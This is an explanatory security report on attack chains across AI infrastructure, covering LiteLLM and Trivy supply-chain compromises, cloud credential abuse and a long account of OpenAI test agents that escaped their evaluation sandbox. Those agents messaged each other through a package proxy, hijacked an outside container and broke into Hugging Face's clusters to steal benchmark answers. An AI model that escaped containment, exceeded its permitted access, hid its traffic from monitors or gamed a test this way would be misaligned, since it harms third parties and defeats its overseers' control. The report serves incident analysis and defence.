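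The attacker then checked that nobody was logging calls to models through Bedrock, and called several at the victim's expense. They also rented a GPU machine at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes, for reasons Brucato and Clark could not establish. The attacker used six roles and five user accounts, which the Sysdig team counts as 19 identities because it treats each login session as a separate identity. An investigator would have had to connect events under those 11 names, and the attacker also changed network address with every request.

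This attack stayed within the victim's AWS account. The attacker tried and failed to assume roles in other accounts, and the only hint of another cloud is one compromised user whose name suggests a connection to Azure. The attack is therefore good evidence of how quickly someone can gain control within a cloud, but not that they can cross between clouds. Brucato and Clark also infer that the attacker used a language model, partly because the attack code referred to a GitHub repository that does not exist. This is plausible, but they could not see the attacker's own machine.

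### Trust without a stored key

Companies can avoid storing long-lived keys, which can be stolen, by having one service confirm a workload's identity to another. OpenID Connect (OIDC), a common standard for this, lets GitHub confirm to AWS that a particular automated job is running. AWS then issues temporary credentials for a role that the customer chose in advance. An intruder who can start the job also receives these credentials.

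Google Cloud describes one such case that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025. In August 2025, attackers put credential-stealing code into Nx, a popular JavaScript development tool. When an employee's code editor at the victim company updated its Nx plugin, the code stole the employee's GitHub token. A group that Google calls UNC6426 used the token to explore the company's repositories and obtained a service account's credentials.

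The group used that account and the trust between GitHub and AWS to obtain a role meant for deploying infrastructure. That role could create other roles, so the group created an administrator role. It went from a stolen token to full control of the AWS account in less than 72 hours, then copied files and destroyed production systems. Because Mandiant could examine the victim's systems, this is the best-established case in this section of an attack crossing between organizations. The customer had connected GitHub to AWS through a role that was too powerful, so the attack didn't require a malfunction in either service.

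Google Cloud reports that 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025 relied on identity compromise. This does not mean that most attacks started with a stolen credential. In the Nx case, for example, the attackers relied heavily on a token that they had obtained through a package.

### Why AI gateways concentrate risk

Many companies use models from several providers and put a gateway between those models and their own applications. An application sends every request to the gateway in one format. The gateway picks the provider, adds the company's key for that provider and forwards the request, so the applications don't need the keys themselves. However, the gateway needs the credentials for every service it connects to, and an attacker who can run code in it may get all of them at once.

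LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, also available as a Python library. Voice&Data reports that TrendAI, the AI security business of Trend Micro, found more than 23,000 LiteLLM instances reachable from the internet. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets models use external tools, was enabled on more than 3,000 of them. TrendAI also found that in some gateway deployments, these tools ran under the same cloud identity as the gateway. A flaw in a minor tool could then give an attacker the gateway's access to cloud services. Reachable instances are not necessarily vulnerable, and TrendAI published the count in a forecast for a market where it sells products. Even so, an internal service that holds keys to several clouds rarely has a good reason to accept connections from the whole internet.

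The LiteLLM gateway allowed only administrators to save the configuration of an MCP server, but its two functions for testing a configuration accepted any valid gateway key, including one with few privileges. A test could run a command on the gateway's machine. The developers seem to have regarded saving as the sensitive operation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that version 1.83.7 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-42271, by requiring administrator rights for testing as well.

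Exploiting the LiteLLM flaw still required a key. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed in *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* that a second flaw removed this requirement. The second flaw was in Starlette, a separate framework for building web services, and affected how it validated the field that specifies a request's destination host. By combining the two, an outsider without an account could run commands with the gateway's privileges on LiteLLM versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6. The Starlette flaw has a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, and a team that saw only that score might well have left it until the next maintenance window.

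Open Source For You reports a score of 8.7 for the LiteLLM flaw and says that CISA added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The listing does not establish that attackers used the two flaws together, since they may have had ordinary gateway keys, which a company gives to many employees and programs.

### Models and datasets that contain code

Many model files contain more than a harmless list of numbers. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, the format behind the ShadowMQ flaws. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include function calls, so loading the file can run code. This flexibility was convenient for researchers whose models contained unusual objects.

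Newer formats such as safetensors store only arrays of numbers and their descriptions, which addresses one part of the problem. A model with a new design also needs code that defines how its parts fit together, and some model repositories include Python files for this purpose. The loading library runs these files if the user has agreed to trust the repository. Datasets can also come with a script that downloads, unpacks or converts the records. Loading such a dataset runs a stranger's program, even though it feels to an engineer like opening a data file. A dataset also played a part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

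Wiz says that when a service runs models supplied by its customers, this is "equivalent to executing arbitrary code". Such a service knows that the models come from strangers, so it can prepare for hostile ones. The danger is less obvious inside a single developer's pipeline, where each team assumes that the files it receives come from colleagues.

Suppose an intruder can change the files that a training job saves but cannot reach the machines that serve customers. The intruder adds code to a saved model. When an evaluator loads the model, the code runs in the evaluation cluster with access to that cluster's credentials. If the model passes its tests, someone copies it to the registry. Serving machines fetch it from there because it has an approved name and version, and the code runs again where customers' requests are processed. The intruder started with write access to one directory in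 the training environment and ended with code in the training, evaluation and serving environments, without having to break into the last two.

Converting the model to a format that holds only numbers would remove the added instructions, provided that the conversion runs in isolation, but it would not undo changes to the weights. Altered weights can make a model give wrong or harmful answers. They cannot read an access token from a disk on their own, so they threaten the surrounding infrastructure mainly when the model can act through tools. Developers who receive a model therefore need to check both whether the file can run code and whether the weights are the ones their colleagues trained.

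Container images travel in the same way. In the SAP case, the Wiz researchers' credentials let them modify images in two registries, though they planted nothing. Machines that later started those images would have run whatever an attacker had added. The model scenario above is a deduction from how the formats work. None of the incidents in this section involved a poisoned model that moved from a training cluster to a serving cluster, but there are real cases involving software packages.

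### From Trivy to LiteLLM to its users

Python developers mostly fetch packages from PyPI, a public index. A project can pin a package to one version or accept the newest. For part of 24 March 2026, anyone who installed the newest version of LiteLLM received a program that stole credentials.

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. The security company Integrity360 reports that in late February an automated bot exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's code repository and stole a privileged GitHub token. It also reports that on 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used access remaining from that breach to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials.

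LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in the automated pipeline that tested and published their software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives three reasons why this was enough to expose the company. The developers had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so the pipeline could fetch a compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, although the scanner needed nothing that the publishing step used. That environment also contained long-lived keys for publishing to PyPI and other registries. Each of these is an ordinary shortcut in a small software company, and a security audit would probably have listed them as separate medium-priority items. Together they allowed anyone who compromised Trivy to publish software under LiteLLM's name.

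The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they appear to have bypassed the company's release process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub contained no malicious changes, so even a careful review of it would not have revealed the attack. Signatures let customers check whether a package came from its supposed developer, and LiteLLM has since introduced them for its container images.

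The first version ran its malicious code only when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. The developer Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the second version was enough to run the code. The code searched for SSH keys (which open remote machines), database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and credentials for AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, and sent them to a server with a name similar to LiteLLM's. It thus gave attackers what they need to continue by the credential route, taken from machines where developers connect applications to several clouds. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* adds that the code could install further malicious programs.

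Users noticed the malicious code quickly, partly by luck. Trend Micro reports that a bug made the code start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machines running it. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, while Sonatype says at least two hours. But LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check, because PyPI had deleted both versions by then. Sonatype puts normal downloads at three million a day, or about 83,000 in 40 minutes and 250,000 in two hours. The number of victims must be well below that, since many downloads are of older, pinned versions and one machine can download a package repeatedly. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its packages and was unaffected. Some victims may never have chosen LiteLLM, because another package they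 used, such as an agent framework, installed it for them.

Accounts of the attack differ on how certain Trivy's role is and where the scan ran. LiteLLM's own accounts describe Trivy's role as a belief and a "present understanding", and say that Mandiant was still working to confirm the source of the attack. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) states as fact that an exploited Trivy dependency exposed the token. Safety's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026) reproduces a record from Google's open-source security team that places the scan in a GitHub workflow, whereas Dholakia and Jaff say that everything ran on CircleCI, a different service.

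On the day itself, Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, told a security mailing list only that the attackers appeared to have used the Trivy compromise. The databases probably repeat early reports like this one. If so, their confident wording adds no evidence.

| Link in the chain | Best account | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Trivy's repository led to a malicious Trivy | Integrity360 | Second-hand |
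| Malicious Trivy took LiteLLM's publishing keys | Dholakia and Jaff | Inferred by the victim, with a plausible mechanism and timing |
| Attackers published malicious LiteLLM packages | LiteLLM | Proven |
| The packages ran on users' machines | Trend Micro | Reported, from crashes |
| Stolen keys led to intrusions at named users | None of these accounts | Not shown |

The Trivy link is very likely real. The malicious scanner was circulating five days before the LiteLLM packages appeared, and LiteLLM's developers say they had set up their pipeline so that the scanner could read the keys. The missing final link matters more for judging the damage. A stolen credential may go unused for months, and a company that discovers an intruder in its cloud may never learn that the key came from a Python package.

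LiteLLM changed its keys, separated the parts of its pipeline and released version 1.83.0 on 30 March. Dholakia and Jaff reported at the time that, based on their investigation so far, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in. But CVE-2026-42271 affects version 1.83.0, as well as the last few versions from before the compromise, which LiteLLM had checked and declared clean. A customer who followed the company's advice and changed every key had solved the stolen-credential problem, but was still running a gateway that an outsider could take over by combining two flaws that nobody had yet publicly combined.

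### TeamPCP and services left open

Researchers had noticed TeamPCP before the Trivy release because of its campaign against cloud servers around 25 December 2025. According to an analysis by Assaf Morag of the security company Flare, summarized in The Hacker News, the group searched the internet for Docker and Kubernetes interfaces, Ray dashboards and Redis databases that their owners had left open, and also exploited React2Shell.

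Attackers can use some of these entry points without exploiting a software flaw. Docker's interface is designed to start containers, and Ray's dashboard can accept jobs for a cluster. Their owners relied on outsiders being unable to reach them. If an attacker can reach them, the precondition is a network connection and the postcondition is code running on the machine, possibly on every machine that Ray manages. At an AI developer, those machines may handle data processing, with access to large collections of training data, or form a GPU cluster.

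TeamPCP automated the next steps with a script that checked whether it was running inside Kubernetes and, if so, fetched a second script made for clusters. The second script collected credentials, copied the first into other pods it could reach and started a privileged pod on every machine, with access to the host's files. An attacker could therefore get from one exposed service to the control plane, and then to every host, without an exploit for the container boundary. Unit 42 describes the same two scripts and lists their file fingerprints, which corroborates Flare's analysis.

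Most of the affected systems were on AWS or Azure. Flare judges that the group chose victims for their usable infrastructure, regardless of industry, and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, relay traffic, steal data and extort victims. Nothing in this account suggests that the group was looking for model weights. An AI company could become a victim simply because it had a Ray dashboard on the public internet.

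The connection between this campaign and the LiteLLM compromise is weaker than the shared name suggests. Integrity360 attributes the malicious Trivy release to TeamPCP, while LiteLLM does not name an attacker in its own accounts. Even if that attribution is right, a common attacker does not show that one breach made the other possible. None of these accounts traces anything used against Trivy to a server captured in December. Integrity360 also attributes the February theft to a bot and the March release to TeamPCP without explaining how access passed from one to the other.

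## A full chain across three organizations: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face. (An agent here is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and runs further commands without waiting for a person.) On the way, the agents took over a code sandbox belonging to a third organization, a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published detailed timelines, whereas most knowledge of chains between organizations comes from the victims alone, because attackers rarely publish an account of what they did.

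The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which drove most of the attack. In OpenAI's testing, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model. Both companies conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face because it might host the solutions. OpenAI says it did not intend any of these actions.

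### From the test environment to a stranger's sandbox

The test environment had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog. A previously unknown flaw in the proxy gave the agents access to the internet. JFrog has since released fixes, and Willison (2026) reports that the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 credit OpenAI staff with finding eight vulnerabilities.

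On 9 July the agents took over a public code-evaluation service connected with CyberGym, a related benchmark. A Modal customer operated the service, which required no authentication. The agents gained root inside the service's container and used it as a base outside OpenAI for storing tools and sending requests. Modal says that its own platform and isolation held. The customer could have seen unusual activity in the container, but the service existed to run other people's code, and OpenAI's report mentions no alert from the customer.

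Hugging Face and OpenAI give different times for this step. Hugging Face's reconstruction has the agents running commands as root from 04:01 UTC, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary by the IT company noze. OpenAI puts the first code execution at 08:30 and the first confirmed root access at 11:34. Both accounts give the same order of events.

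The agents still needed a way to upload a file to Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found 14 valid access tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. The tokens belonged to Hugging Face users, and anyone who had them could upload files in those users' names. Such an upload would look to Hugging Face like ordinary activity by an existing user.

### From a dataset to several clusters

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets automatically, for example to show visitors the first rows. Programs called workers do this in Kubernetes pods, using a loader that follows each dataset's configuration. The loader checked web addresses in the configuration against an approved list but did not check references to local files, which could lead outside the dataset. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a worker opened a dataset that referred to the worker's own files and returned the contents of those files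 as if they were part of the dataset.

That was the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems. They had not yet run any code there, but they had production credentials and the worker's source code, which may have helped them with the next step. The same loader also treated some configuration text as a template and ran any code it contained. The agents used this second flaw to run their first command on a worker at 16:07, about eleven and a half hours after the first disclosure.

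Cloud machines can fetch temporary credentials for themselves from a metadata service. Hugging Face's pods could reach this service, so code in a single pod could obtain the identity of the whole machine. The agents used that identity to request more Kubernetes tokens. At 19:53, according to noze, they started a privileged pod with access to the host's files, which gave them root access to a production machine. They then spread to eleven machines.

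Meanwhile, the agents were collecting the secrets that Kubernetes stored for Hugging Face's services. According to OpenAI's timeline, they had a key to the source-code repositories at 19:32 and a key to the company's private network at 20:18. They also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so they could issue valid tokens themselves.

At 22:43 the agents used a credential for a shared connector, a service that gives staff and programs access to several Kubernetes clusters. Because of an old provisioning error, the connector belonged to Kubernetes' unrestricted administrator group. The agents reached this point less than seven hours after their first command on a worker. Hugging Face describes the result as administrator access across several internal clusters. OpenAI's report describes it more cautiously as administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, plus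 a privileged pod in another, but later refers to administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters.

The next day, the agents used a token they had forged with the signing key to download the file they were looking for, a private 731 MB CyberGym file, to the Modal container. By 17:28 they had a copy inside OpenAI's environment. Even after getting the file, they connected the Modal container to Hugging Face's private network that night, and early on 13 July they downloaded four private code repositories.

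The table lists the steps in order. The last column is partly inferred from what each component does, because the accounts give less detail about the alerts than about the agents' actions.

| Step | The agents needed | The agents gained | Owner | What the owner could observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the test | A place in the evaluation | Internet access | OpenAI | Traffic through a proxy that the tests were allowed to use |
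| Code sandbox | Internet access | Root in an outside container | A customer of Modal | Code running in a service built to run code |
| Upload | An exposed user token | A dataset that workers would open | Hugging Face | An upload from a valid account |
| First loader flaw | An uploaded dataset | Production credentials and source code | Hugging Face | A worker returning its own files as data |
| Second loader flaw | An uploaded dataset | Code in a production pod | Hugging Face | Unfamiliar commands in a pod |
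| Worker to host | Code in a pod that could reach the metadata service | Root on a production machine | Hugging Face | A new privileged pod |
| Shared connector | A credential from the cluster | Access to further clusters | Hugging Face | Requests from a valid internal account |
| Private network and repositories | Stored keys | Internal devices and source code | Hugging Face | A new device with a valid key |

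OpenAI owned the first step but could see little of what followed, because its agents were working from someone else's container. Hugging Face could see the later steps but could not tell that the customer who uploaded the dataset was a program in another company's test. The agents also sent commands and results through well-known public websites, which a reputation-based filter would not flag.

### How large the attack was

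Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters of related actions, that ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. These figures come from its timeline summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The interactive replay in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* gives the exact total as 17,613, which matches the sum of the daily counts in noze's summary.

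| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up an outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and its Kubernetes clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face for only a little over half of that time. Just under 58 hours passed between the first disclosure of a worker's files and the last recorded action, which fits the company's figure of "roughly two and a half days", which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. More than a quarter of the recovered actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before Hugging Face's production systems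 had disclosed anything. The campaign's start date depends on whose logs one uses, because OpenAI dates the agents' first contact with an outside website to just after midnight on 8 July, a day before the first action that Hugging Face recovered.

By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 production workers. This is probably a better measure of the damage than the number of actions, because most of the actions "went nowhere", according to Hugging Face (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The number of actions is also a minimum, because Hugging Face reconstructed it largely from logs that the agents left in the Modal container, and these may not include work the agents did by other routes.

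There is independent evidence for part of the busiest day. A security vendor found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data, and described them in a sponsored SC Media article, *Dead drops in public*. The vendor retrieved 510 of the 544 files, which the agents had uploaded between 17:01 UTC on 11 July and 01:38 the next morning. The files show the agents using cloud credentials to enter a cluster, becoming root on a host by three separate routes and abusing an internal access service, which agrees with the companies' accounts. They also include tools for searching disk backups and databases that seem to have little to do with finding test answers.

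### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in the package proxy, at first to ask for files that were missing from their tasks. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the proxy. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using these notes and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report does not say what the team did about this. The first notes arose from faulty tasks, so the behaviour could easily have looked like a problem with a few badly built tasks.

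The next signal came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported scanning of ports (the numbered entry points of machines on a network) in the research environment. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, possibly because they thought scanning was normal in a hacking test. But agents had gained administrator rights over the proxy the day before, and they kept those rights until July.

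On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the proxy, and it stopped working. While repairing it, responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had taken control of it. They took the proxy offline, removed the credential that research workloads shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. This was a quick and fairly thorough repair of one server. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

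OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message exchange at the time or did not understand it. Staff had therefore treated a series of events with one cause as separate problems: an irregularity in training, a noisy test and a broken server. Repairing the server could not fully remove the cause, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the notes and the unintended internet access were available, and its later review found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. The rebuilt proxy no longer had the old flaws, but the agents using it came from a model that had learned to look for flaws of that kind.

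Hugging Face could not have connected these signals. In May, OpenAI's agents had used six exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository and a small relay program on the company's site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. Even if Hugging Face had noticed the activity, it would have seen only slightly unusual activity on users' accounts.

### Detection and reconstruction

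The two companies spent several days investigating the same attack separately. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to its report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff back to ExploitGym, and they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered that its agents were the attackers. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response.

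While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face obtained the agents' logs from the Modal container, and it matched them to its own records from pods, machines and its public interface. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually identified. Relying on that search would have left most of the stolen credentials in use. Hugging Face used language models to decode the rest and build the timeline. It first tried commercial models, which refused because they could not distinguish an investigator's questions about attack code from an attacker's. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines, and says this reduced days of work to hours.

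Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the timeline it published on 27 July, changed several parts of its first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The announcement had described both entry points as ways of running code. The timeline corrected this, as Elastic explains. The first entry point only disclosed files, and the second ran code. A company that had responded to the announcement by banning scripts in datasets would still have been exposed to the first flaw, which needed no script and gave away production credentials.

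The account of detection also became less favourable. The first announcement credited an AI-assisted system with flagging the compromise by connecting separate signals. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised their priority or combined them at the time. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals only afterwards. The attack reached production on a Saturday, and one of Hugging Face's first fixes was to make serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so a weekend delay probably explains part of this.

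The accounts of what happened to Hugging Face's source code still do not quite match. In its first announcement, Hugging Face said that its software supply chain was clean. According to the timeline, the agents had been able to write to its repositories, but a review found no unauthorized commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI reported in August that agents had changed a private repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge changes) and triggered an automated workflow. Someone then closed the request and deleted the branch without merging it. Hugging Face may have meant only that no changes remained when it looked.

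### Whether one change would have stopped it

OpenAI's main recommendation is that companies use several independent controls for prevention, detection and response, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. Since the incident, it has barred its riskiest workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly. It also claims that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

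That claim is plausible, but OpenAI has published no test that would let an outsider check it. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June responders received an alert and correctly identified the test that caused it, but they let the test continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and in this case that rule might have mattered more than the new monitor.

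Hugging Face closed both loader flaws, tightened the rules for starting pods and, according to noze, blocked pods from reaching the metadata service. Its general lesson, which Willison quotes, is that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." In other words, a person could have found the same weaknesses, but the agents could try many more routes and switch much faster when one failed.

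Outside commentators differ on which weakness was decisive. According to noze, badly managed identities made the attack serious: the overpowered connector, the readable signing key and the stored network key. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* divides the attack into seven familiar steps, including finding a credential that worked everywhere. Rapid7 focuses on an earlier stage, arguing that package proxies and evaluation systems are part of the security boundary when they stand between a capable agent and the internet. Akamai and Rapid7 sell security products, but the timelines from the companies involved in the incident support the facts behind all three arguments.

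The connector is less likely to have been the single point of failure because the agents had the keys to the repositories and the private network more than two hours before they used it. Limiting its permissions would have protected other clusters, but probably would not have kept the agents from the source code, and perhaps not from the CyberGym file. Removing one route to root on the host would have done little, since the vendor's files show three. Requiring a login on the Modal service might only have sent the agents to another poorly protected machine.

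Two changes look much stronger. If OpenAI had kept the evaluations switched off after 5 July, or had run them without any path to the internet, the agents could not have started. That would have protected every possible victim, but it would have delayed the tests or made them less realistic. For Hugging Face, the best candidate is to process datasets in workers that hold no useful credentials and cannot reach the metadata service or the rest of the cluster. An attacker who exploited both loader flaws would then have gained almost nothing. Repairing the two flaws also closes this route, but the company would still depend on the loader having no others.

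### What escaped damage and what is still unknown

Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' public models, datasets, Spaces (small hosted applications) or packages, and its published container images matched their expected fingerprints. It says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym. The agents also read operational records of search queries from an internal database, but they did not change the database, and network logs rule out bulk copying from it. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

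OpenAI has not named the research model or "Organization 1", a storage platform where the agents used a customer's exposed credential to keep files and stolen data. Hugging Face's first announcement does not include the time of the first alert, so it does not show how long the agents kept working after a security tool detected them. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings and had two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face had also brought in outside specialists, but noze found no independent forensic confirmation for Hugging Face's systems as of late July.

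The two repositories the vendor found were public during the attack. They contained a working AWS credential, several access tokens and a database credential with no expiry date. The vendor collected these without logging in and reported them to the affected party. Whether anyone else copied them first is unknown.

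## Why mixed hardware, software and ownership hide chains

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about one attack, and they needed days to put it together. To find a chain before anyone uses it, defenders have to know which software is running, its version and settings, and which flaws other people have already found in it. In mixed infrastructure, each owner has only part of this information, and some of it isn't known to anyone.

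### An incomplete inventory

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured how much software an AI system can involve. They listed the jobs such a system must do, such as scheduling training or storing models, and used a language model to suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, confirmed its use in production. The resulting reference stack has 48 projects, at least one for every job, each fixed at a released version.

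The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are packages that their developers list as required. Tracing what those packages require in turn gives 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, so an engineer who chooses these projects also takes on nearly four lines of package code for each line of project code. Of the project code, 51 million lines belong to software that all stages share, such as container, build and monitoring tools, so a flaw there could give an attacker a step in a chain through data processing, training or serving.

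These figures are a poor measure of danger, because most of the packages probably contain nothing useful to an attacker, and no company necessarily runs this exact set. The count is also too low. Cesarano and Monperrus left out GPU drivers, which programs load as they start, and programs' requests to the Linux kernel, and they counted only the direct dependencies of components written in C and C++. Several of the single-machine chains ran through the GPU driver and the boundary between container and host, so a company that built its inventory the same way would miss some of the components most relevant to a container escape.

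Container images also make chains harder to see. An image is often built on someone else's image, which may itself be built on a third, and each can add packages from several sources. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no single manifest lists everything in the final image. Many companies also use Nvidia's ready-made images for both training and serving, so one update can change both stages.

Models are even harder to track. An outsider can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source code and comparing the results, but training a model twice produces different weights because tiny differences in the order of the arithmetic accumulate. A matching checksum therefore proves that a file is the one its producer listed, but not that the training ran as the producer describes. Compressed versions of a model also commonly keep the original's name. A company that learns an intruder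 was in its training cluster may struggle to identify which serving machines hold affected models. A similar tracking problem arose in 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the data where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to those models.

Even with a good list, a defender must match it against known flaws. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary scanners often fail at this. A scanner identifies a program by comparing its responses with a database of signatures, and the mainstream databases contain few AI components. The scanner must then determine whether the version is older than the fix. This is easy for Nvidia's Container Toolkit, because 1.17.4 comes before 1.17.8. But builds of llama.cpp, a program for running models,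 have numbers like b7824, and other projects use labels such as "2.3.dev" or "latest". Scanners built for ordinary version numbers may stop with an error or misread these labels, reporting flaws that are absent and missing ones that are present. Yang and colleagues built a scanner to fill this gap, so they have a reason to emphasize it, but anyone can check their examples.

### Different versions and different protections

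A developer that serves one model on four chip families depends on drivers from several makers, which release updates on their own schedules. The developer can't infer anything about AMD's driver from a flaw in Nvidia's, and may be able to infer little about another Nvidia machine.

The best evidence comes from tests of GPU clouds, companies that mainly rent out accelerators and are known in the industry as neoclouds. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests of 25 providers and 32 clusters, carried out for the research firm SemiAnalysis between April and July 2026. The testers compared installed software with the minimum versions recommended in its makers' security bulletins. In one comparison, Azure passed all four checks, while an unnamed provider with a low overall rating failed all four, with outdated CUDA, container software and network-card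 firmware. Yet Azure's Nvidia driver was below the minimum in both environments where it was checked. An Azure customer could therefore have had an up-to-date Container Toolkit and an outdated driver on the same machine.

Only a handful of the providers tracked security bulletins automatically, and most patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. At several providers, the testers could still escape from a container through CVE-2025-23266, the toolkit flaw that Nvidia had fixed in July 2025. The escape gave them root on a virtual machine, and they went no further. At a provider that separates customers only by containers, the same flaw would have given them a server running other customers' workloads. One CVE can therefore have very different postconditions, and the vulnerability database cannot show which applies to a given cluster.

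Memory protections vary in the same way. Two machines with the same A6000 card and driver differ in their exposure to GPUBreach if only one has ECC switched on. None of the Rowhammer attacks described earlier targeted a TPU or a Trainium chip, so developers have no basis for calling those chips safe or vulnerable.

Network isolation depends on settings too. Many GPU clusters use InfiniBand, a fast network that separates customers with partition keys. One provider had created a private partition for the testers but left the default partition active, so they could list 532 host names and endpoints, including those of other customers. At another provider, the testers' four machines could not reach each other, although they could see 80 machines across the network. An attacker could use such a list to find targets, although the list alone does not give access to them.

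| Finding on one platform | What a defender must know to apply it elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Escape through Nvidia's Container Toolkit | The toolkit version, and whether a virtual machine surrounds the container |
| Takeover of the host through Nvidia's driver | The driver version, if the machine has an Nvidia GPU at all |
| GPUBreach | The card, its type of memory and its ECC setting |
| Other customers visible on the network | The partition keys of that cluster |
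| Altered firmware that survives a change of customer | Whether the provider reinstalls firmware between customers |

A company with six suppliers would need 30 answers to fill in this table, and only the suppliers can give some of them. The answers also go out of date with every update.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows that mixed hardware can cause confusion even without an attacker. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. At the time, Anthropic ran the model on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and sold it directly and through Bedrock and Vertex AI.

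The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

The second bug was a misconfiguration of the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own service. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code.

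The third bug was in the TPU compiler, and a workaround for a separate problem had hidden it. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 because the TPU version sometimes discarded the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause, and the compiler bug began to affect answers. The bug came and went depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

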